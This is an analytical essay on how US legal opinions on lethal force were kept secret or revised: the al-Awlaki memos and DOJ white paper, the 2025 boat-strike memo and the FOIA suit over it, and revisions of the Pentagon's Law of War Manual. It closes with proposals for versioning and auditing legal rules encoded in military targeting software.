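Barron left the Constitution until last. He accepted that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures probably protect a citizen abroad to some extent. For due process he used a test that weighs a person's interest against the government's, including the burden of giving the person more procedure. He concluded that the government owed al-Awlaki no further process if four conditions held:

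- His activities posed a "continued and imminent" threat to Americans.
- "The highest officers in the Intelligence Community" had reviewed the facts.
- Capturing him was infeasible.
- The CIA and the military kept checking whether capture had become possible.

For the Fourth Amendment, Barron drew on cases that allow the police to use deadly force against a dangerous suspect who would otherwise escape.

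In the released text, Barron never explains what "imminent" means, as emptywheel and others noted. The Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011) gives the fullest public explanation. It is an unsigned white paper whose draft is dated November 8, 2011, nearly six weeks after the strike. According to the white paper, the government does not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. An official should instead consider how long the opportunity to strike will last, whether acting now would reduce harm to civilians, and how likely a strike is to prevent later attacks. The white paper adds that if an al Qaeda member was recently involved in activities that posed an imminent threat, and no evidence suggests he has given them up, his part in the group's continuing campaign supports a finding that he is an imminent threat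 now.

Under the white paper, whether someone poses an "imminent" threat depends mostly on his role rather than on whether an attack is about to happen, which is the word's ordinary meaning. Once officials classify someone as an operational leader who plans attacks, he can remain an imminent threat for years, and a lack of new information about him counts against him. The white paper's standard for whether capture is feasible is just as loose. Capture is infeasible if US forces cannot manage it during the "relevant window of opportunity" or if the host country refuses consent, and undue risk to US personnel may also count. A short window can therefore make the threat look more imminent and capture look less feasible. An al Qaeda leader hiding in rural Yemen would nearly always count as an imminent threat who could not feasibly be captured.

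The white paper also relaxed the requirement for who had to decide. Barron had relied on a review by the country's highest intelligence officials, but the white paper requires only "an informed, high-level official". It also covers any senior operational leader, whereas Barron had approved the killing of one named man. OLC had widened its interrogation advice in a similar way between 2002 and 2003. The widening mattered less this time because the white paper only explained the government's position and did not authorize anything, but it shows how easily conditions weaken when someone summarizes an opinion.

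### Almost four years to publication

| Date | Event | Time since the July memo |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2011 | The CIA kills al-Awlaki | 14 months |
| November 8, 2011 | Date on the draft white paper | 16 months |
| June 2012 | Two Senate committees get the white paper in confidence | 23 months |
| February 4, 2013 | The white paper leaks | 31 months |
| April 2014 | An appeals court orders the July memo's release | 45 months |
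| June 23, 2014 | The public can read the redacted July memo | 47 months |

The July memo was published 1,438 days after it was written. Secrecy may have protected the operation for the first 441 days, before the strike. Secrecy for the remaining 997 days is harder to justify, though the administration had a reason. Yemen had allowed US airstrikes on condition that the United States not acknowledge them.

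In June 2010, before Barron signed the second memo, New York Times reporter Scott Shane asked for OLC's opinions on targeted killing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed its own request in October 2011 and asked, among other things, "how to define imminence in this context". OLC at first refused to confirm that most of the documents existed. In January 2013 Colleen McMahon, a federal district judge, ruled for the government. She rejected, among other claims, the argument that the memo had become the agencies' working law.

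Officials then began defending the killing in public. The Justice Department officially released the white paper four days after the leak. John Brennan, at his confirmation hearing as CIA director, told senators that OLC's advice set the legal boundaries for operations. In May, Attorney General Eric Holder wrote to the Senate that the decision to target al-Awlaki had been lawful, and the next day President Obama acknowledged authorizing the strike. In *The New York Times Company v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the government had properly classified the memo and could keep its operational details secret, but had waived secrecy for the legal analysis. The First Amendment Coalition credits the memo's release partly to members of Congress, who had threatened to block Barron's nomination as a judge unless they could see the memo. The government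 released the February memo in August 2014 (Bennett, *February 2010 OLC Opinion on the Al-Awlaki Strike and the CIA*, 2014).

The ruling gives future officials an incentive not to discuss killings in public. The government lost because its leaders had explained themselves publicly, so an administration that stayed silent would have a better chance of keeping its legal reasoning secret.

### Why the family's two lawsuits failed

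Al-Awlaki's father sued in August 2010 to stop the government from killing his son. Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December. He held that the father had no standing, partly because al-Awlaki could have come forward and sued for himself. He also held that the political question doctrine left the targeting decision to the elected branches. He did not have to decide whether the case would have exposed state secrets.

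In 2012 al-Awlaki's father sued again, this time for damages, together with the mother of Samir Khan, another American killed in the September 2011 strike. They also sued over the death of al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman, who was killed two weeks after that strike by a US missile apparently meant for someone else. Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed the suit in April 2014. She rejected the argument that courts could never hear such a case, but Congress had not given the families a right to claim damages from the officials, and she declined to create one for wartime decisions. Officials had not targeted Khan or Abdulrahman, so she found at most negligence in their deaths, which does not violate the Constitution. No judge ever decided whether al-Awlaki had met Barron's conditions.

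### What critics and defenders dispute

Dixon Osburn of Human Rights First told Courthouse News that an imminent threat in international law means a specific threat in the near future, and that the white paper requires neither. The white paper cites September 11 to argue that if the government had to wait until preparations for an attack were complete, it might not have time to stop it.

Defenders also have a better argument, which is that the law of armed conflict lets a state attack members of an enemy armed group at any time, whether or not they pose an imminent threat, so the condition gave al-Awlaki more protection than a Yemeni member of AQAP would have had. But this argument depends on Barron being right that the war extended to Yemen, and according to the Times, the CIA generally relied on national self-defense, where imminence matters much more. The condition also added little protection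 because it is nearly always met.

The ACLU objected that a case about detaining someone on a battlefield cannot justify killing suspects anywhere in the world. It also objected that the white paper assumes the target is a senior operational leader, which is what a court would need to decide. The white paper argues that there is "no appropriate judicial forum" because a judge would have to supervise predictions about when and how to use force. That argument is convincing when a commander has minutes to act, but officials had more than fourteen months between the July memo and the strike. A judge could have examined the evidence in secret, as judges already do for intelligence surveillance.

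The missing facts are a problem for both sides. Barron repeatedly limited his conclusions to the facts "represented to us", and the Times reported that he and Lederman took the unusual step of studying and citing the intelligence themselves. The Times also suggested that readers mistook the white paper for a general license to kill because it left out the details about al-Awlaki. That may be true, but the government has withheld those details from the released memo too. Amnesty International's *USA* (2017) called for enough disclosure for outsiders to assess whether particular attacks were lawful. Outsiders cannot assess even the one attack that Barron approved, because the memo's first eleven pages are missing.

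### Conditions that someone can check

Circumstances changed between Barron's signing of the memo and the strike. AQAP tried to bomb cargo planes bound for the United States in October 2010. Yemeni troops surrounded and searched a village where al-Awlaki was reportedly hiding, but didn't find him. The Yemeni president's hold on power weakened, and the CIA took over the lead in the hunt. The evidence against al-Awlaki probably grew stronger over these months, while the chances of capturing him must have varied. Barron's memo required the agencies to keep watching for a chance to capture him, but the released text does not name anyone who had to confirm, on the day of the strike, that each condition still held. The CIA's waterboarding had already shown that conditions have little effect if nobody checks whether they are met.

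When lawyers approve an action on conditions, they should write each condition so that the person applying it can answer yes or no from the available evidence. They should also name that person and say when the answer expires. "Imminent" fails this test unless someone defines it. A checkable version might require an intelligence report from the past thirty days that connects the target to a plot in progress. A reviewer could see the thirty-day limit, an engineer could build it into a system, and lawyers who thought it too short could argue for a longer one.

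In targeting software, a condition like this could become a single entry in a person's file, such as "imminent threat: yes". Under the white paper's approach, that entry could stay in place until someone found evidence that the person had given up terrorism. It would be safer for the entry to expire, so that the system stops recommending the target unless a named official renews the entry on fresh evidence. A slow renewal could let a dangerous person escape, so the interval should be chosen carefully and review should be prompt.

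Engineers should also work from the opinion itself, not the white paper. A system based on the white paper would have accepted the judgment of any informed, high-level official about any senior operational leader. Engineers also need to know whether the opinion is still in force. According to emptywheel's *DOJ Places David Barron's Anwar Awlaki Memos*, OLC put both memos on a list of opinions that "may not reflect the Office's current views". An engineer could not tell from that label whether to keep or remove a rule based on either memo.

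## The secret memo on boat strikes since 2025

On September 2, 2025, US forces carried out a deadly attack on a boat in the Caribbean Sea that they suspected of carrying drugs. A lawyer at OLC signed a memo on the legality of such attacks three days later, whereas Barron had signed his second memo fourteen months before the CIA killed al-Awlaki. The 2025 memo was still secret in early December 2026, so the public knows its reasoning mostly from anonymous sources and from members of Congress who have read it. How OLC came to write it is better documented, because the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, another legal advocacy group, sued to obtain it and the government had to answer under oath.

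### Oral advice, a strike, then a memo

Paul Engelmayer, the federal judge in Manhattan hearing the case, set out the dates in *Opinion & Order* (2026). On July 25, 2025, President Trump issued a directive authorizing the Department of Defense to use military force against "foreign criminal groups" designated as terrorist organizations. On August 5, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an execute order, which tells forces to carry out an operation. The order reportedly allowed strikes on suspected drug boats without requiring forces to identify anyone on board. The first strike followed on September 2 and the memo on September 5. The department later extended the campaign to the eastern Pacific.

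Trump announced the first strike as an attack on "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, in a post that ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reproduces. The August order did not require forces to identify the crew, but they may have done so that day anyway.

OLC first gave its advice at a meeting "several weeks" before it finished the memo, according to *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026), a sworn statement by the career OLC lawyer who supervises the office's answers to disclosure requests. Lawyers in the White House Counsel's Office who advise the National Security Council had asked for the advice, and senior lawyers from the White House, the council and three other agencies attended the meeting. Charles Young, then the nominee for Army general counsel, similarly told a Senate hearing in October 2025 that an "interagency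 lawyers working group" had produced the opinion, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *OLC Drug Cartel Memo FOIA*.

Watzel does not date the meeting, but he writes that the advice came before the president decided to authorize military action. If he means the July directive, the meeting took place at least six weeks before the memo, which fits "several weeks". If the meeting took place in August, OLC advised after the directive, though probably still before the first strike. Watzel was relying on what other officials had told him. Written drafts may also have circulated, since he refers to "prior communications", but that is a guess.

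More importantly, outsiders can't tell from Watzel's statement which of the memo's conditions, if any, applied on September 2. He writes that OLC had provided "some of this advice" before it completed the memo, and that the memo explains the legal basis in more detail and covers how to carry out the operation. OLC also gave its early advice on interrogation and on al-Awlaki orally, but both times it finished a written opinion before the act it was asked about. This time the strike came first, so a lawyer who found a serious flaw in the advice while writing it up would have had to tell the White House that US forces had just killed people illegally.

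The strikes have continued throughout the lawsuit. In a May 2026 brief, the ACLU (2026) cited a New York Times count of 196 deaths as of May 27. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) put the toll at 234 by September 30, a figure the legal news site Law&Crime repeated on November 21. *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that the government has not conclusively shown that the boats were carrying drugs.

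### What OLC reportedly argued

According to nearly every account, the memo's central claim is that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Outside armed conflict, a government may kill a suspected smuggler only as a last resort, to stop an imminent threat to someone's life, but in an armed conflict it may attack enemy fighters at any time. A boat's crew could therefore be criminal suspects or lawful targets depending on whether an armed conflict exists, a question that OLC answered in secret.

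The memo is about 40 pages long and takes much of that answer from Trump's statements, according to a New York Times report summarized in Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memo justifying Trump's lethal boat strikes*. Watzel confirms that National Security Council staff or other executive branch bodies supplied the facts in a statement appended to the memo. He doesn't describe anyone outside the executive branch checking them.

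Reporters have attributed several other arguments to OLC, and they do not fit together neatly:

- The strikes are collective self-defense, meaning force used to help other countries under attack, on behalf of allies such as Mexico and Colombia. Raw Story's *‘Significant problem’* attributes this to the Guardian's sources and notes that it departs from Trump's public explanation.
- The target is the drugs and not the people, according to The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025).
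- Drugs such as fentanyl could count as chemical weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported that OLC refers to this argument, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*.

If The Intercept is right, its report may explain the August order, because forces aiming at cargo don't need to know who is on board. The cargo would be a military objective, perhaps because its sale pays for the cartels' weapons, and the crew's deaths would be harm to weigh under the rule of proportionality. This is inference, since nobody has published the passage. The proportionality judgment would also be hard, because the crew's deaths are nearly certain and the military value of one shipment is small.

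OLC also reportedly concluded that people who authorize or carry out the strikes are protected from future prosecution. As with the CIA's interrogators, this protection would come from relying on official advice, not from true immunity. Anyone who took part in the September 2 strike acted before the memo existed and would have to rely on the oral advice or the order itself. The defense that Congress created for interrogators in 2005 would not cover them. *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (Maurer, 2026) already discusses how a future administration might decide whom to charge.

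### The public defense and the objections

The ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* quotes the administration's public claim that the strikes are on "firm legal ground". The administration has also publicly called the people killed narcoterrorists. Supporters have supplied some of the reasoning. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy judge advocate general of the Air Force, told a Washington Times podcast that one of their arguments is that traffickers intend to harm people because they want to create addicts. Another retired military lawyer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that cartel leaders know some users will die. Both points help to show that trafficking is a grave crime, but they do much less to show that it is an armed attack, as the reported theory requires.

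In the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration for Legal Justification of Deadly Boat Strikes*, the plaintiffs argue that the rules on law enforcement apply, so the government must first try measures such as arrest. WOLA, a research and advocacy group that works on Latin America, argues that the strikes are murder under section 1111 of the federal criminal code and can't be war crimes, because there is no war. If there is no war, a soldier who kills a suspect may be guilty of murder, because the main defense, that lawful killing in war isn't murder, doesn't apply.

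In 2010 Barron could at least cite the 2001 law authorizing force against the groups behind September 11 as authority for a killing. For the boat strikes, the public record points to a directive from the president. The memo could show whether OLC found any authority in a statute, which would be among the most useful things to learn from it.

Members of Congress and their staffs gained access to the memo in mid-November 2025, about ten weeks after its date. The ACLU quotes one senator as calling it "broad enough to authorize just about anything". Unlike outside critics, the senator had read the memo, but readers without access to it cannot check whether the description is fair.

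### Why the memo became working law

The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. The government first claimed three exemptions for the whole memo: it was classified, a national security statute protected it, and it was privileged. In a brief of May 22, 2026, the U.S. government (2026) defended the first two only for parts of the memo. Engelmayer therefore focused on privilege, which could keep all of it secret.

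Two of the privileges protect frank advice. The deliberative process privilege covers what officials tell one another before a decision, and the attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice. An agency loses both when it turns the advice into its working law, the rule it actually applies, because it can't apply a rule to people while describing it as mere advice. Engelmayer relied on a 2019 appeals court decision that forbids agencies to keep "a body of secret law".

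The government replied that OLC doesn't order strikes, and that a president who is told an attack would be lawful can still decide against it. Its letter of July 20, 2026, described legal advice as "only one of many inputs" into such decisions (U.S. government, 2026). This argument is convincing for the decision to begin the campaign, but less convincing for an officer deciding whether a particular boat is within the rules, because that officer must follow the legal limit.

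Most of the evidence of how the department used the memo came from officials' testimony. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified on April 30, 2026, that commanders were rigorously following it. The U.S. government (2026) answered that the plaintiffs had misread him. On July 15 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, discussed the memo at his confirmation hearing, and the ACLU (2026) sent his remarks to the judge the next day. The government objected that Caine, Young and Blanche had only been answering senators' questions.

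In his 66-page ruling of September 30, Engelmayer found that the Department of Defense had treated the memo as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes" (quoted by the ACLU), so neither privilege could protect it. The plaintiffs had also argued, in a brief by the ACLU (2026), that OLC wrote the memo too late to count as advice before a decision. The government answered that argument with Watzel's account of the earlier meeting.

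Engelmayer's finding depends on what an agency does with an opinion, whereas the Second Circuit's al-Awlaki ruling relied on officials' public statements. Staying silent would therefore give an agency less protection against disclosure. But outsiders still need some way to learn what the agency is doing, and in this case they learned much of it from public hearings.

### Who had read it, and why that mattered

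The third privilege, the presidential communications privilege, could still keep the whole memo secret. It protects confidential communications that the president or close advisers ask for or receive while the president is making a decision. It covers final documents as well as drafts, and facts as well as advice. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*, the government claimed in court that the privilege applies even to records containing binding law. Common Dreams reported that Engelmayer asked at the June 2026 hearing, "Wouldn't that be true of any OLC memo?"

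Engelmayer accepted that the privilege covered the memo when OLC wrote it, because White House lawyers had asked for it to help the president decide. But he held that the government can waive the privilege by sharing a document outside the "limited circle of presidential advisers and staff" for a purpose other than informing the president's decisions. Public release of the memo could therefore depend on whom the government has shared it with and why.

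The government gave little evidence about who had seen the memo. Earl Matthews, the Department of Defense's General Counsel, swore that only "appropriately cleared people with a need to know" had seen the department's copy. These were some senior officials and military leaders, or their lawyers. Engelmayer replied that needing to know the legal limits of his authority does not make a commander a presidential adviser, ABC News reported. He could not tell whether the people Matthews described were close enough to the president to count as advisers, or whether anyone had used the memo to explain the operation to military personnel. Matthews said only that access to copies held elsewhere was "limited and strictly controlled".

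Engelmayer therefore ordered the government to submit, within 14 days, a sworn list of everyone who had seen any part of the memo since September 2025. The list had to give each person's name and title, when and why they saw it, and how the government knew this. The government could send the names to him alone, under seal. He also ordered the government to give him the memo.

The government handed over the memo but resisted the list. On October 8 it asked Engelmayer to reconsider, arguing that circulation within the executive branch can never waive the privilege and that the order violated the separation of powers. The government does have a practical concern, because a president may tell officers less about the legal basis of the orders they must carry out if telling them can end the privilege. Watzel had warned in May that the risk of disclosure could lead officials to seek "less detailed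 oral advice". Such advice would leave a worse record, and much of the record of the boat strikes already began with a meeting.

Engelmayer denied the motion on October 27 and called each argument "baseless". He wrote that the list gave the government "a straightforward path to victory" if its account of tight control was true. On November 10 the government filed a second declaration by Watzel and a supplemental brief. Engelmayer issued an order about the declaration on November 17, and the government answered the next day. On November 20 the ACLU filed a nine-page brief arguing that the new submissions "reinforce what was already apparent", that the privilege does not apply (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*). No decision on the privilege had appeared by early December.

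Engelmayer also noticed that a commander could follow the memo without having seen it, if someone passed on its conclusions by other means. The department could do this with software, for example by building OLC's conclusions into a program that sorts boats into those that forces may attack and those they may not. The program's operators would apply the secret interpretation every day without appearing on a list of people who had read the memo. The interpretation would probably still be working law, because the department would be applying it. But the presidential privilege might survive, because the document had never left the inner circle. A record of who has access to an opinion would therefore have to include every system that applies it.

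### Disclosure and reversal compared

Secrecy on this scale is partly a choice. According to Just Security, an online forum on national security law, the administration almost immediately published OLC's memo on the military operation in Venezuela in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. In that memo, OLC set out the arguments but left it to the president to determine whether the operation was constitutional, so publication did not strengthen OLC's role.

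OLC could withdraw the boat-strike memo, as Goldsmith withdrew Yoo's, and a president could revoke the July 2025 directive. A statute would be more durable, and Bert (2026) argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could end the strikes through the annual defense authorization act. The Senate may also have leverage over disclosure, as it did with Barron's nomination, because the president has nominated T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, as a judge. Fidell and Lepper (2026) oppose his nomination in *On the Gaiser Nomination*, partly because of the strikes.

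| | Interrogation memos | Al-Awlaki memos | Boat-strike memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit loosened** | The ban on torture | Limits on killing a US citizen abroad | Reportedly, the limits on killing suspected smugglers |
| **Written opinion before or after action** | Before the waterboarding it approved | 14 months before the strike (second memo) | Three days after the first strike; oral advice came earlier |
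| **Who could read it while secret** | Selected officials; military lawyers saw a draft report based on it | Selected officials; two Senate committees received a summary | Selected officials; members of Congress and staff from November 2025 |
| **Time to public disclosure** | 22 months for the August 2002 memo, by leak; about five years for the March 2003 memo | 47 months for the July 2010 memo, redacted, by court order | Still secret after 15 months |
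| **How it was or could be reversed** | OLC withdrawals, an executive order and statutes | Congress could amend the statute; OLC has marked both memos as possibly outdated | OLC withdrawal, a new presidential order or an act of Congress |

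## Public revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual

The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) is a public document that sets out how the department interprets the law of armed conflict. Outsiders began objecting to parts of it soon after it came out, and the department has revised it three times, twice in 2016 and once in 2023. All three revisions gave civilians more protection on paper. The interrogation, al-Awlaki and boat-strike memos had no such critics at first, because the government withheld them from nearly everyone who might have objected.

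### What the manual is and who can change it

The Law of War Manual began in the late 1980s as an update of the Army's 1956 manual on land warfare, and in the mid-1990s it became a project to write a manual for all the services. According to Newton's *Framing Thoughts on the DoD Law of War Manual and this Commentary*, the services had agreed on a text by 2010, but the Pentagon did not publish a manual until June 2015. The published manual is nearly 1,000 pages longer than the Army's. It has no concise index, and its December 2016 edition has 7,029 footnotes. Newton doubts that it works as a quick reference during operations, so its main users are probably lawyers, who then advise commanders.

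The manual guides those lawyers but is not law. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-27*, a field manual for soldiers and marines, describes the Pentagon manual as the Defense Department's authoritative statement on the law of war and defers to it where the two conflict. But in the manual's statement of purpose, the department reserves the right to change its interpretation and notes that other agencies may not share its views. It adds that the manual creates no rights enforceable in court, so a family whose house US forces had bombed could not sue on the ground that the attack broke the manual's rules.

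The Defense Department can amend the manual on its own authority, without the agreement of outsiders. A working group of its lawyers drafts the revisions, and the General Counsel's office publishes them and takes outside comments by e-mail. In 2023 the group also consulted lawyers at the combatant commands, the State Department and the Justice Department, according to *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), a post by Caroline Krass, then the General Counsel, on Articles of War, a blog hosted by the US military academy at West Point.

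### Journalists as possible spies

The 2015 edition called reporting on military operations "very similar to collecting intelligence or even spying", according to Torbati (2016) in *Pentagon revises law of war manual after criticism of press treatment*. It also said that some journalists could be "unprivileged belligerents", people who take part in a war without the legal protections of a soldier.

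Press groups objected to how commanders might use this language. The Committee to Protect Journalists pointed out that a reporter with that label would lose the rights of a prisoner of war and could face criminal trial, and that a conviction for spying can carry the death penalty. The International Press Institute's *Ambiguities in U.S. Law of War Manual pose potential threat* conceded that the manual was not legally binding, but warned that commanders might read the vague wording as permission to stop reporters from publishing, and that other countries might copy it.

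According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to the DoD Law of War Manual* (2016), department lawyers met with journalists and media groups over several months and released a revised manual on July 22, 2016, 13 months after the first edition. The revised manual states that "engaging in journalism does not constitute taking a direct part in hostilities". It also accepts that reporters may need to meet people on the enemy's side, as the Committee to Protect Journalists noted in *Pentagon's revised Law of War Manual recognizes role of independent journalists* (2016).

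Both editions started from the rule that journalists are generally civilians, so the revision mostly changed what a hurried commander would take from the section. It kept the exception that journalists can be combatants "if they otherwise acquire such status", as Smithsonian Magazine (2016) reported. They could lose protection by publicizing information to direct artillery fire at an enemy target, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *War manual redefines reporters* (2016). That exception seems defensible, since directing artillery is fighting, but a commander still has to judge what the reporter intended.

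The department also published itemized notes on its changes to this section. *Pentagon's Law of War manual revises military journalists' status* (2016) reproduces them. It comes from Military Reporters & Editors, an association whose members had complained about the first edition. The notes explain several of the changes. For example, the drafters cited existing press policies so that nobody would think the manual had altered them. They also listed two footnotes in other chapters whose cross-references they had corrected.

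### Workers and human shields near a target

The next revision, on December 13, 2016, dealt with proportionality. The 2015 edition had stated that harm to munitions workers and other civilians employed at military objectives "would be understood not to prohibit attacks". On that reading, a commander judging whether an attack would cause excessive harm could disregard the expected deaths of 200 munitions workers.

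The drafters reasoned that people near a target had in some sense "accepted the risk". Critics writing for Just Security in 2016 rejected this, because civilians do not lose the rule's protection by standing or working close to something the enemy may attack. The drafters' reasoning had also appeared in passages on medical personnel.

The department held public forums on the subject for several months, ExecutiveGov reported. General Counsel Jennifer O'Connor gave a speech on targeting law on November 28, and critics objected to the idea that commanders could give less weight to civilians who had made a "choice to support military operations". When the department released the revision two weeks later, it had apparently dropped any express statement of that idea, according to Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016).

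Under the revised text, commanders "must consider" the factory workers. Human shields, civilians whose presence protects a military target, "must be considered as civilians" unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Savage (2016) noted in *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat* that this was the second time in a year the department had changed the manual because of criticism.

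Four experts responded on Just Security within two days. One of them, the law professor Geoffrey Corn, had seen the text shortly before its release. In *Initial Observations on the Law of War Manual Revision*, he praised three changes and identified three that he thought fell short. Sean Watts, another of the four, worried that a new passage on choosing the least harmful of several equally useful targets would restrict commanders too much.

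The main remaining dispute was whether the enemy's conduct can make a civilian's death count for less. The revised manual still lets commanders treat the defender's responsibility for civilians near a target as "a factor that may be considered". One of its footnotes quotes the supporting argument that taking extra care around human shields rewards the enemy for using them. Adil Haque, another of the experts, replied that the defender's wrongdoing has no bearing on whether the attacker may strike. His view seems stronger for people forced to act as shields, who have done nothing to deserve less protection. A commander can rarely tell whether a shield is there by choice.

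The revision also introduced new problems in its footnotes, without explanation. One footnote cites research by Janina Dill, who interviewed commanders and heard from some that an attack is proportionate if nothing more can be done to reduce the civilian harm. Dill considered this view wrong, because even unavoidable harm can be excessive. Officials said in a briefing that readers should not assume the department agrees with the manual's footnotes, although its introduction describes them as support for the main text.

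The manual's 2015 and 2016 editions were also inconsistent with the Joint Chiefs' 2009 method for estimating collateral damage. They generally excluded military medics and wounded soldiers from the proportionality judgment, whereas the Joint Chiefs' method included them. Programs built faithfully from each document would have produced different results for the same field hospital.

### Eight years to a presumption of civilian status

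Forces often cannot tell whether a person is a fighter or a building is a barracks. A legal presumption determines what they must assume until they have better information. According to the 2015 manual, "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" in customary law for people or objects.

Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* compared that sentence with the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which provides that in case of doubt a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States has not joined the protocol, so the dispute was over whether customary international law binds it to the same rule. The critics also accused the drafters of citing their sources improperly. Their position had further support from the department's own report on the 2015 US airstrike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan,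 which concluded that US forces should have presumed the compound to be civilian.

The drafters had argued that a presumption would make US forces hesitate and encourage fighters to hide among civilians, which "likely would increase the risk of harm to the civilian population". This is a serious policy argument, but it does little to show what customary law requires.

Critics had already raised the point when the department released the December 2016 revision. Officials answered that the update did not cover the passage, and they invited further comments. The department did not correct the passage until July 31, 2023. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A new section also requires feasible steps to verify targets.

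This time much of the criticism came from military lawyers. *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, published in Articles of War and written by someone who had advised commanders on targets, objected that some doubt nearly always exists and that the manual does not specify how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Every practitioner the writer had spoken to disliked the change. A second part disputed a claim by another contributor, Michael Meier, that the presumption already reflected US practice. Lawfare raised a related worry from the other side, that the ways of overcoming the presumption and the sections left unrevised could limit its effect. Both criticisms stem from the missing standard of certainty, which an engineer would have to supply as a number.

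| | 2015 wording | Revised wording | Time to correct | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Journalists** | Reporting can resemble spying | Journalism is not direct participation in hostilities | 13 months | When a journalist loses protection |
| **Workers at military targets** | Harm to them does not rule out an attack | Commanders must consider them | 18 months | Whether the enemy's conduct lowers their weight |
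| **People of uncertain status** | No presumption of civilian status | Presume protection unless information indicates otherwise | 8 years | How much certainty overcomes the presumption |

### The same text in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense does not appear to have revised, suspended or replaced the manual in 2025 or 2026. Its *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*, a page on the General Counsel's website, still referred lawyers to the manual in August 2026.

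The practices around the manual have changed much more than the manual itself. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Hegseth replaced senior military lawyers and abolished teams and other mechanisms meant to limit civilian harm. According to Corn's *Making law of war training optional is a recipe for disaster*, the Army has made training in the law of armed conflict optional, leaving the choice to junior commanders. In March 2026, Hegseth ordered a review of the department's legal offices in a Department of War memo, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026). The memo is less clearly a loosening, because its suggested division of work would leave operational law with the judge advocates, as Defense One reported.

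The boat strikes show a more basic limit, because the manual's rules on attacking enemy fighters matter only once someone has decided that an armed conflict exists. OLC reportedly decided that in its secret memo. The department could therefore begin killing people it had previously treated as criminal suspects without changing the manual, and a comparison of the 2023 edition with the text in use in September 2025 would have shown no difference.

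### How much openness achieved

Publication let people outside the government find specific errors, and the department corrected several of them while the same administration was still in office. OLC's interrogation memos also had able critics in 2003, but they were officials who could not take their case to the public. The December 2016 changes lasted, although the department released them five weeks before Donald Trump first took office. *Pentagon updates war manual to better protect civilians*, in The Express Tribune, reported that during the campaign he had suggested loosening the rules of engagement. His first administration did not revise the manual, though it could have loosened those rules without doing so.

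It is harder to know whether the better wording changed any attack. If Meier was right that US forces already presumed civilian status, the 2023 revision mostly matched the text to their practice. If his critics were right, it added a requirement, but without a standard that a reviewer could check.

Making the revision public also did not require the department to explain it. Krass's announcement described the duty to presume civilian status but did not mention that the department had denied this duty in the manual for eight years, or answer the old edition's argument about fighters hiding among civilians. A lawyer who had relied on that argument would have learned that the department no longer accepted it, but not why.

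### What software teams could copy

Each release of an encoded legal rule should have its own version number. The manual has only dates, which can mislead. Newton dates the first revision May 31, 2016, but the public did not get it until July 22. Dates would be even less reliable for software, because one unit may install an update weeks after another. An investigator would need to know which version a system was running at the time of a strike, as well as when someone approved that version.

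The 2016 notes on journalists are a good model for recording changes. For every altered rule, engineers should record the date of the change, the reason for it, any other rules that depend on the altered one, and whether the change allows the system to do more or less. They should also keep the old version available, as the department did in July 2016, so that reviewers can compare the two. The trouble with the footnotes suggests that engineers should keep rules apart from background material. Otherwise an AI model with access to the whole manual might treat the commanders' mistaken view of proportionality as a legal test.

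An e-mail address for comments is useful, but a department can still leave a comment unanswered for a long time, as happened with the objection about civilian status. Officials running a military software program should publish a list of open objections and give a named official a deadline for answering each one. Where the rules are secret, the outside reviewers with clearances should include both specialists in civilian protection and military lawyers who use the system, because it was people who had to apply the rule who complained that it lacked a standard of certainty.

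## Finding the legal rules inside military software

People have to find a legal rule in a program before they can give it its own version number. An encoded legal rule is any part of a military system that settles or shapes a legal question, and many of these rules don't look like law. A rule might be a table of blast distances, a cutoff on a confidence score, or a tendency that a language model picked up in training. An inventory should record where each rule is, who can change it, and whether anyone else would notice the change.

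| Where the rule sits | Who can usually change it | How visible a change is |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | The regional combatant commander or a delegate | Removals carry a date and a reason, but omissions leave no trace |
| Data behind collateral damage estimates | Weapons specialists and population analysts | Users receive new tables, but as technical updates |
| Civilian-casualty cutoff | The president or defense secretary, or the combatant commander if they set none | Appears in operational orders, which are often secret |
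| Identification threshold | The command, or engineers if it leaves the choice to them | A single number, easy to overlook |
| Written rule set | Anyone with permission to edit the rules | Readable line by line |
| A language model's training | Usually the developer | Shows only in the model's behavior |
| A language model's system instructions | The developer, a contractor or the unit running the model | Readable, if someone keeps the old versions |
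| Filters around a model | Whoever operates them | Users may notice only more or fewer refusals |

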